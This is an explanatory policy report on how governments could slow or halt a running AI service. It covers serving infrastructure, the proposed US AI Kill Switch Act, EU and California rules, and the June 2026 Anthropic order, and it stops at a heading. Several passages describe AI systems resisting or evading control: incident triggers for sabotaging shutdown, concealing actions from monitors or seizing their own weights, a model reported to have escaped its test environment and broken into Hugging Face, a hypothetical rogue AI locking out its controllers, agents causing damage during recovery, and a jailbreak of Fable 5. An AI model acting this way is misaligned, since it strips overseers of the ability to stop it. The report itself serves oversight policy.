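# Government orders to slow or halt a running AI service: technical options, verification and precedents

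## How a hosted AI model runs and where it can be slowed

A government order to slow or halt an AI service applies to a company already running a trained model for users, a phase engineers call deployment to distinguish it from training and testing. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still in committee when Hall described it in *What even is an AI kill switch?* for Scientific American in September 2026. At least one order has already affected users. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Willison (2026), a programmer testing the connection about once a minute, logged a successful call to Claude Fable 5 at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and a failed one at 9:59.

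A full stop is easy to recognise from outside, but "throttle" is a much less clear term. What throttling would require depends on how a user's question reaches the model and how the answer is returned.

### The path of one request

Most people use large AI models without having a copy of them. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the user's device sends text to those servers and receives text back. That is why an order to one company can affect millions of users at once. (It is also why such an order does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.)

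When a user types a question into an app, the app passes it to the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. The first machine to receive the request is a gateway, which checks the login or secret key sent with it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, separately checks whether the account may use the model and whether it has stayed within its rate limit, the cap on requests or tokens per unit of time. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Rate limits* rules apply the cap to a whole customer organisation, so a company with a thousand employees counts as one account.

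A request that passes goes to a router, which picks a server. Leading providers handle billions of requests a day, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for better mathematics in this field, and their routers typically use simple rules such as sending each request to the shortest queue. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes routers that rely on periodic snapshots of each server, which may be out of date by the time the router uses them.

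A safety classifier may check the text before the model answers, while it answers, or both. The classifier is a smaller model that blocks or reroutes requests or answers it flags as harmful.

The next step is inference, which means running the trained model to produce an answer. It requires more than one accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, its account of faults in its service in 2025, that it splits its models over tens of chips or more. Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips read the whole question at once and store intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache. In the second, decode, they write the answer one token at a time, reading through the model again for each token.

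Reading an entire model to write one token for one person would waste the hardware, as *GAUSS* (2026) points out, so servers write answers for many people together. In early systems, a group of requests had to wait until the longest answer in it was done. Current systems use continuous batching, in which waiting requests replace finished ones after every token step. If the working memory fills up, the server can remove a half-finished request and resume it later, but it must then recompute or reload the data it had stored for that request.

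The tokens travel back to the user as the model writes them.

### Who controls each point

Several companies may own the machines on this path. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts possible interventions by level, from chips and buildings up to the software and communications links through which an AI system acts. Every level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch, who may be someone other than the model's developer. Owners can act narrowly or broadly, for example by blocking one internet address or many at the network level, or by disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre at the infrastructure level.

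Officials can use the guide to ask where the incident comes from, what is the least disruptive action that would end it, who owns that switch and how to reach them, and how anyone will check the result. Feldgoise and colleagues report no tests of any of these switches, so their scheme identifies possible interventions without showing that a given one works. The table below applies the scheme to the path of a request.

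| Point in the chain | Who controls it | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own software and agents | Business customer | Revoke one agent's key | Disconnect every agent |
| Gateway and account checks | Developer, or the cloud company for its own customers | Suspend one account | Refuse all requests for a model |
| Router and classifiers | Developer or cloud company | Block one kind of request | Send all traffic to another model |
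| Servers and chips | Data centre operator, which may be the cloud company | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the site |
| Network links | Carriers and internet exchanges | Block one address | Cut every link to a site |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Cut supply to one site | Cut supply to a district |

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. AWS also runs its own checks for misuse, and under the policy in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* it does not share the stored questions and answers with the developer. If a government ordered only the developer to halt the model, the developer could not switch off the Bedrock copy itself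 and would have to ask AWS to do it. Some cloud arrangements work differently. For example, Anthropic also lists a Google Cloud offering that it manages itself.

The faults of 2025 give some idea of how a change spreads through such a network. Anthropic deployed a correction to its router on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September. The rollout to Bedrock was still under way when the company published its account of the faults. Stopping a model needs far less testing than repairing one, so those twelve days are a poor guide to the speed of an emergency stop. But the correction reached different platforms at different times, and an order with a single deadline would have to either allow for such differences or forbid them.

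*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, lists six escalating responses to an escaped AI system: monitoring, voluntary revocation of credentials or network access, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the facility by its operator, forced disconnection from the network, and disconnection from the electricity grid. Each can fail. The developer may not control all the machines running copies of the model. A data centre operator may refuse to shut down, and a court order takes time. Blocking network access requires reaching many private firms, and the block fails if one path is missed. If the site is disconnected from the grid, backup power keeps it running.

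That is a harder case than a company that receives an order and intends to obey it. If the company controls the servers, the third rung is probably enough. Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. Colgan and colleagues add that serving a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect.

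Some critics think the ability to stop a service is itself a danger. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an August 2026 opinion piece in CyberScoop, compares a mandatory switch to the 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government guaranteed access to private communications. Researchers found a serious flaw in that chip a year later. An attacker who gained control of a mandatory switch could take down every bank or power company that depends on the model. The comparison seems weak for the upper rows of the table, since a hosted service already has a gateway and account checks, and its operator can already turn it off. It is stronger for new switches controlled by outsiders. One proposal in Hall's article, from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, would have each data-centre chip stop unless a message from the authorities arrived every minute,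 so anyone who could block that message could halt the chips.

### What "slow" could mean

A hypothetical service, used here as an example, has 1,250 servers with 8 accelerators each. Each server can generate 4,000 tokens a second, so the whole service can generate 5 million. Demand peaks at 4 million tokens a second, which leaves a fifth of the capacity spare, and falls to 2 million at night. The average answer is 800 tokens long, so the service completes 5,000 answers a second at the peak.

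An order to slow this service could refer to its total output of tokens or to the speed each user sees. Suppose a server works on 100 answers at once, and each user receives 40 tokens a second and waits 20 seconds for a full answer. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) sets out how larger batches make each token step take longer. An operator who packs more answers onto each server can therefore slow every user down while total output stays the same or rises. If the example service halved everyone's speed, an answer would take 40 seconds, but the service could still produce 5,000 answers a second, the same amount of work as before, provided the servers had enough memory to hold twice as many unfinished answers.

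The number of users is another loose measure. If a few business customers send most of the traffic, the company could close half of all accounts and lose very little traffic.

None of these quantities reflects what the model is doing. Eight hundred tokens of recipe and eight hundred tokens of attack code put about the same load on the chips. A government worried about cyberattacks would care about the difficulty of the tasks the model may take on, and might not mind how many recipes it writes. A government worried about the electricity supply would also care about the number of recipes. Some controls over the depth of the model's work already exist. InfoQ (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 came with an "effort" setting, which governs how much the model reasons and spends on a request, and with budgets for whole tasks. Developers built these controls to help customers manage costs, and a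 low setting does not block dangerous requests.

The last quantity is how long an agent may work alone. An agent is a model that runs in a loop: it chooses a step, uses a tool such as a web browser or a payment system, reads the result and chooses again. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the software company Cognition, an employee says that earlier agents could stay on a task for a couple of minutes, "maybe an hour", whereas the company now leaves Fable 5 to work through the night. This is marketing material, but the trend it describes is plausible. A one-hour limit on unattended work would end these overnight jobs but barely affect people who ask questions in a chat window.

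A company that receives an order has five main ways to comply:

- A rate limit caps requests or tokens per unit of time, for one account or for the whole service. The model remains as capable as before, and users who exceed the cap must wait or try again.
- Compute throttling reduces the chips, clock speed or electric power available to the model. The service then produces fewer tokens a second at most, whatever users ask it to do.
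- Capability gating blocks some tasks, tools or users while the rest of the service continues. For a blocked request the company can use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model instead of refusing it.
- Rollback replaces the running model with an earlier version. Traffic can continue at full volume, with the older model's abilities and also its faults.
- A full stop ends all inference of a model for all users. It is the simplest of the five to define and the most disruptive to people who rely on the model.

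### Half of what?

Even with the method settled, a numerical target in an order, such as "cut the service by half," can mean several things for the example service.

If the order means half of capacity, the company switches off 625 of its 1,250 servers. The rest can generate 2.5 million tokens a second, which is 62.5% of peak demand because the service had spare capacity. At the busiest time, the service falls short by 1.5 million tokens, or 1,875 answers, a second. If the order means half of peak traffic, the limit is 2 million tokens a second and the shortfall at peak is 2,500 answers a second.

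Neither reading of "by half" halves the model's daily output, because neither ceiling has any effect at night, when users want only 2 million tokens a second. Suppose demand stays at its peak of 4 million tokens a second for twelve hours and at its night level for the other twelve, an average of 3 million. Halving capacity lowers that average to 2.25 million, a cut of a quarter, and halving peak traffic lowers it to 2 million, a cut of a third. Halving capacity also leaves half a million tokens a second unused at night, so customers could move less urgent work to those hours.

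A company would presumably choose the reading that costs it least, and it could do so in good faith.

### Agents in the middle of a task

When a service refuses a new question, the only effect is that the user gets no answer. An agent stopped halfway through a task may already have placed an order without recording it, or moved some files and not others.

Agents are also easier to interrupt than single questions, because one task consists of many requests. One example task in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) takes 18 calls to the model and 13 to tools, and a rate-limit refusal on any of the model calls interrupts the work unless the software retries successfully. If the example service ran at half capacity and turned away requests at random during the peak, each call would have a 62.5% chance of acceptance. Without retries, the chance that all 18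 got through would be about one in 4,700. Real software does retry, and a sensible operator would turn away new tasks before interrupting those already running. Still, a cap that looks moderate to people asking single questions could stop nearly all agents.

An agent interrupted partway through a task may do harm when it tries to recover. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail and payment applications, in which an agent's code had failed after some of its actions had already taken effect. It compared the databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. In 30 of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, the agent did harm as it tried to recover, and the damage was still in place at the end of the run. Weighted to represent the full collection of runs, the estimated rate is 24.6%, with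 a range of roughly 16 to 34%. In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated an action, such as placing an order twice. In the others, it deleted a user's data or made a new mistake.

These agents had run into errors in their own code rather than being shut down, and most of the runs came from older models, so the percentage should not be applied to government orders. The harm came from agents that kept working after a failure, and that mechanism probably does apply, though to some orders more than others. A full stop leaves half-finished work but no agent to continue it. After a rate limit, a short suspension or a rollback, an agent will try again, and after a rollback it may be running on a different model.

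*Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a paper by Zhang, Sharma and colleagues from the chip company NVIDIA, draws a similar distinction between pausing a piece of work, replacing it with a new version and cancelling it for good. It also found that cancelling is not quite instant. Across 18 trials in which a request was aborted and replaced, 170 tokens from the old request still reached the receiving software, because the server had already queued them and work already sent to a chip cannot be called back. These delays last a few seconds at most, which is trivial for a government. An agent's actions on outside systems are a bigger problem. Saving an agent's state and restoring it later does not undo a payment, and *ACRFence* (2026), which surveyed 12 major agent frameworks, found none that guarantees that an action happens exactly once. A resumed agent may also fail to notice what has changed.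 *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user changed the instructions partway through, and found that even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions.

An order could avoid much of this by refusing new tasks and letting those in progress finish. Starting a task can fail separately from continuing one. On 11 November 2026 OpenAI reported a fault "preventing users from starting new Workspace Agent runs" but did not mention any trouble with runs already under way. The fault lasted 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026). The time needed for tasks to finish depends on a small number of very long jobs. In Anthropic's figures for its programming agent Claude Code, which The Decoder reported, the median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026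 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A grace period of an hour would have covered almost all such stretches then. It would not cover a job that runs all night, and it would be the wrong choice if the agents themselves were doing the damage.

In that case the company has to stop the agents at once, and somebody has to find out what they had already done. The developer can see the requests that reached its model, but usually not the customer's bank account or database. The customer can revoke the agent's passwords and keys and isolate it from other systems, as TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends, and then go through the records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed the recovery systems that researchers proposed this year and found that all of them still require someone to reconcile the actions that had already reached outside services.

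## What the legal texts let a government order

Of the laws and proposals written specifically for AI models, only the European Union's AI Act is in force with a power to take a running model off the market. The most detailed American text is a bill that was still in committee in September 2026. California has a governor's order and a set of recommendations but no statute, and an earlier Californian bill died when the governor vetoed it in 2024. (When American officials acted against Anthropic in June 2026, they had to use an export-control law.)

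### Which companies, and after what kind of incident

The bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026.

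The bill covers a company that meets three conditions. It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one. It offers that technology to others through an API or a hosted service. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt, and the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

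These thresholds have some odd effects. If the price of renting chips halves, a model needs twice as much computing power to reach $100 million. A company could argue that a model released this spring is not yet covered because it earned nothing last year, though a court would probably count revenue from all the developer's AI products. A company that only publishes weights for download seems to fall outside the bill because it runs no hosted service.

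The definition of a covered company could include cloud resellers. AWS, for example, runs copies of other companies' models that the developers cannot switch off themselves. Because the definition includes anyone who operates a system built on such a model, AWS could be covered if it earned enough from the technology, and the government could then send the order directly to AWS.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of event qualify:

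- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights.

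Only the clause on deaths and damage contains a number. Under the clause on loss of control, a government could arguably issue an order if an agent ignored its instructions while managing a hospital's records, even if no patient was harmed. A dangerous ability alone does not count as an incident.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, gives two recent cases as reasons for the bill, but the bill may not cover either. In one, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the other, the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. The Secretary could not have issued an order in the Anthropic case based on those abilities alone, without one of the four events. The OpenAI case began in a test, and CyberScoop's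 opinion piece objects that the bill's testing exemption excludes "the exact scenarios" that prompted it.

The exemption for red-teaming, or adversarial testing, arguably does not cover the OpenAI case. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company's servers has left that environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle the matter by adding that the exemption ends when a model leaves the controlled environment.

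### Stopping and slowing are in different lists

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. Lieu's office describes the bill as requiring the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, but the bill's list does not include throttling.

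The next paragraph of the bill gives a graduated list of measures that the Secretary "shall consider" when writing the rule. The list covers most of the ways to comply with an order to slow a service. It includes throttling the inference rate, users' access or the allocation of computing power, and disabling or restricting a capability. The last measure is to switch customers' operations that rely on the model to a backup or an older release. This differs a little from an ordinary rollback because it is mainly meant to keep a customer's work going, and a bank could satisfy it by switching to another company's model.

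A duty to consider throttling is weak, because a Secretary could consider it, decide that it was too hard to define, leave it out of the rule and still comply with the law.

The two parts of the bill also apply at different moments. The graduated measures are for cases where there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. The emergency power requires an incident that has already happened. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". As drafted, a credible risk could trigger measures under the rule but not an emergency order. (Three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or loss, so an order could still come well before a catastrophe.)

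### What "proportionate" could add

After an incident, the Secretary may order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That action "may include" any of the four stopping abilities. The emergency clause does not mention the graduated list.

A government lawyer would stress that the words "may include" make the four abilities examples, so officials could also order a rate limit, a ban on one tool or a return to last month's model. It would be strange if the power to switch a service off did not include the power to halve it. A company's lawyer would answer that Congress listed the slower measures in one place and then referred to a different list in the emergency clause, presumably on purpose. Because the daily fines are large, a court might want clearer wording before accepting the government's reading.

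The government's reading seems better to the extent that "proportionate" has to mean something. But the government might win that argument and still not get the service slowed. Unless the earlier rule required an ability to throttle, nothing would have obliged the company to build or test one, and only the tools for stopping the service would be certain to be ready.

The word "proportionate" also limits what officials can do. If the agents on one customer's account had gone out of control, suspending that account would usually be enough, and the company could argue that a full stop went too far. However, the order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The bill tells the Secretary to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule, but does not repeat this requirement for an emergency order. A grave incident could therefore justify a full stop that did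 more damage than the incident, though the Secretary could take that damage into account.

### After the order arrives

The bill sets no deadline in hours. The company must also, "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and the telemetry (the system's operating records), notify operators and users of the order and its likely effect on them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The department must then check this by audit, telemetry or inspection.

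The need to preserve telemetry affects how a company should shut down a service. Cutting power to all 1,250 servers of the example service at once could destroy any records not yet saved to permanent storage. Refusing new requests first and saving the records before switching off would take slightly longer but leave investigators with more records to work from.

The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in effect meanwhile. The Secretary must answer within five days, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used all 48 hours could therefore wait until a week after the order for an answer. At its average of 3 million tokens a second, the example service produces about 324 million answers a day, so a full stop would deprive users of nearly 2.3 billion answers in that week. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington,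 D.C., within 60 days of the order. US courts have accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous mining operations on that basis.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. A company that fixed the fault in its model after three weeks would have missed the 48-hour window and would depend on the Secretary's goodwill or the court.

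The fine for disobeying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, against $2 million for other violations. The maximum fine would be ruinous for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more than the maximum fine each day. The Secretary can impose fines only after notice and a hearing, but may also ask the Attorney General to sue. A court order would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

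One clause could weaken all of this by excusing violations caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency.

### The power already in force in Europe

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission may "request" that a provider take steps to comply with the Act, carry out mitigation measures, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that does not comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover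 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, roughly what the American bill's maximum fine would add up to in a month.

The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall come from product law and fit a hosted model loosely. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back from the businesses and organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, whereas Article 93 is about models, so the Commission has to apply them by analogy. The analogy is easy for a model that runs only on the provider's servers. Withdrawal would presumably close it to new customers, and recall would also disable it for existing ones. "Restrict" could mean less than either, such as removing one product from sale. All three powers concern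 the European market, so a provider could comply while still serving the rest of the world.

An order to slow a service could fall under "mitigation measures". The Act has no closed list of these, so a rate limit, a block on certain tasks or a return to an earlier version could qualify if it reduced the risk. The Commission must first evaluate the model and have a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Oddly, the article applies the "serious and substantiated concern" test to mitigation but not to restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". General EU principles of proportionality would still apply, and it would be hard to defend a recall on weaker evidence than a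 rate limit requires.

The European Commission could act against a model purely because of what an evaluation showed it could do, even if no incident had occurred. This is the biggest difference from the American bill. The European procedure is slower, though. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can turn the provider's promises into binding commitments. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. It can afterwards go to the EU courts, but filing a case does not by itself suspend the measure.

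The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. As with the American exemption, it is not entirely clear whether this covers a model that escapes from a test.

### California

California's SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of very large models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of training and of the copies under their control. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is much weaker on shutdowns. An Assembly committee analysis, written while the bill was under debate, described its shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only", meaning that developers had to state whether they could shut a model down but did not have to be able to.

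Newsom returned to the idea after agents built by AI companies broke into other firms' systems in 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the new order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), dated 18 September, told a state agency to report by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of several changes to the law, but it does not require companies to do anything. One of the changes was a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that the switch works.

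The vetoed bill, SB 1047, dealt with the developer's own ability to shut down its models. The recommendations of 18 November, which the Governor of California summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further by giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. A related proposal would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, which could restrict one use of a model without affecting the rest of the service.

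According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters report, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This condition has the advantage of letting the people who know the system choose a remedy first, so the state does not have to decide between a rate limit and a rollback at short notice. But it also takes time, and officials would need some way to tell a refusal from a slow or failed attempt. The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, which is still long for a cyberattack in progress.

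None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

### Other proposals

Two other efforts in Congress are at an earlier stage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could end California's plans before they take effect. In the House, three members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November with a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. One of the three, Sara Jacobs, described the outline as a floor that states could build on, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*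 in the trade publication Bureau of AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Most of these measures concern how models are made, and users of a running service would notice little. The waiting period, however, restricts what a finished model may do. The developer would have to stop its own staff from using the model to build its successor, while customers might go on using it for everything else.

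The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

### The texts side by side

The table leaves out the plans that do not yet have enough detail to compare.

| Text and status | Trigger | Permitted action | Deadline | Proof of compliance | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: proposed | A covered incident has occurred | Stop inference, end or suspend access, shut down, perhaps other "proportionate" steps | "As soon as practicable" | Company confirms, then the department audits | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days; court petition within 60 days of the order |
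| EU AI Act, Article 93: in force | "Necessary and appropriate"; for mitigation, also a serious concern after an evaluation | Compliance steps, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Set by the Commission | Documents and evaluations of the model | Chance to respond first, unless urgent; EU courts |
| California recommendations: not law | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Shutdown | Immediate | Verified protocols and a demonstrated ability to shut down | Depends on the eventual bill |
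| California SB 1047: vetoed in 2024 | Developer's own plan | Full shutdown by the developer | "Promptly" | Annual independent audit | No state shutdown order to appeal |

### The dispute over a mandated switch

Critics argue that an attacker could capture a mandatory switch and cut off every customer at once, and this argument holds no matter how good the officials are. CyberScoop's piece calls the switch a backdoor and compares it to the Clipper Chip, but concedes that the analogy has limits because the encryption chip endangered secrecy, while a kill switch endangers availability. It also warns that foreign governments will not want to depend on agents that Washington can order shut off.

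Under the bill, the Secretary sends an order and the company carries it out. The government has no access to the controls, so "backdoor" is the wrong word for what the bill requires. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argued in the sponsors' press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. Such controls have some precedent outside AI. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants routinely use systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous.

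The security argument still has merit, because the bill requires companies to be able to stop their systems but doesn't require them to protect that ability from theft or misuse. Requiring two people to approve a full stop, for example, would reduce the danger from a stolen password, though it would add a short delay. CISA's standards for shutting a system down would be voluntary and might not appear until 180 days after enactment, three months after the deadline for the mandatory rule.

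Another technical worry is that the switch will fail when it is needed. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), open with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. They treat this as science fiction and a poor basis for policy. If it did happen, an order to the developer would achieve little. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly today, and that if the companies would not act, the realistic route was through the courts. Supporters of the bill can accept this and still want it. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of The Alliance for Secure AI, pointed out that no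 law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems at all. A tested mechanism would help in the many cases less extreme than a company being locked out of its own servers.

The complaint about vague triggers applies more to some texts than others. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Bureau of AI observes that "emergency" in the California text and "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act outline are matters of judgement, and that neither text states what evidence would be enough. The Kill Switch Act is clearer about who decides, and its figures for deaths and damage are measurable. Its clauses on concealment and unintended goals are not measurable, and critics at CyberScoop think these clauses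 give CISA far too much discretion. The same critics consider revenue and computing power poor measures of danger.

Some discretion is hard to avoid, because a power that waited for 10 confirmed deaths would be useless against a fast-moving attack, and no one can list every way a model might go wrong. The yearly update of the definitions also lets the Secretary consider a model's capabilities, which partly answers the complaint about revenue. But an official could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples in advance, which the bill does not require.

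A government could abuse a shutdown power to punish a company that had criticised it or to help a competitor. TechRound, in *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, describes this as a design problem, because a power in too few hands becomes "a political or commercial weapon" and one spread among too many is useless when it matters. Several features of the Kill Switch Act would help an official who wanted to misuse it. The Secretary who issues the order also rules on the petition against it. The Act requires a report to Congress but sets no due date. Nonpublic information the company submits is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which protects trade secrets but makes outside scrutiny harder.

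The sponsors' best reply is that the government has already shown that it can shut down a model without any of these rules. Lieu's office called the Commerce Department's use of export law "awkward", and Lieu wants officials to have "clear authority and process". According to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein similarly concluded that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent framework for when to use it. H.R. 9917 would improve on this because it defines what counts as an incident, requires a report to Congress and provides a route to a named court. The improvement would be larger if the bill replaced the older powers, but it neither repeals nor limits them, so an official could still use export law to avoid the new conditions.

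## Orders already given against running AI services

The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic is probably the best documented order against a running AI service, because the company published its account the same night and reporters later obtained the government's letters. Other governments have also cut off chatbots, usually in a single country.

### The warning and the letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped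 test Fable 5 before the release and had approved it.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A technique for getting past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

Accounts differ on what happened on Friday, 12 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the company said that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not heard about a national security threat before then. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic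 90 minutes to pull AI models*, which relays an Axios report, places the first demand in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time and describes the 90 minutes as the time left before licensing restrictions. In other accounts, the 90 minutes began with the letter that came later.

That letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it must apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened the company with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed.

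Formally, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement rather than ordering a shutdown. He did so through an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comments that normally precede a regulation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

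This speed is appealing in an emergency, but it also means that nobody outside the department had to check whether the order's wording suited the service it applied to.

### How quickly access ended

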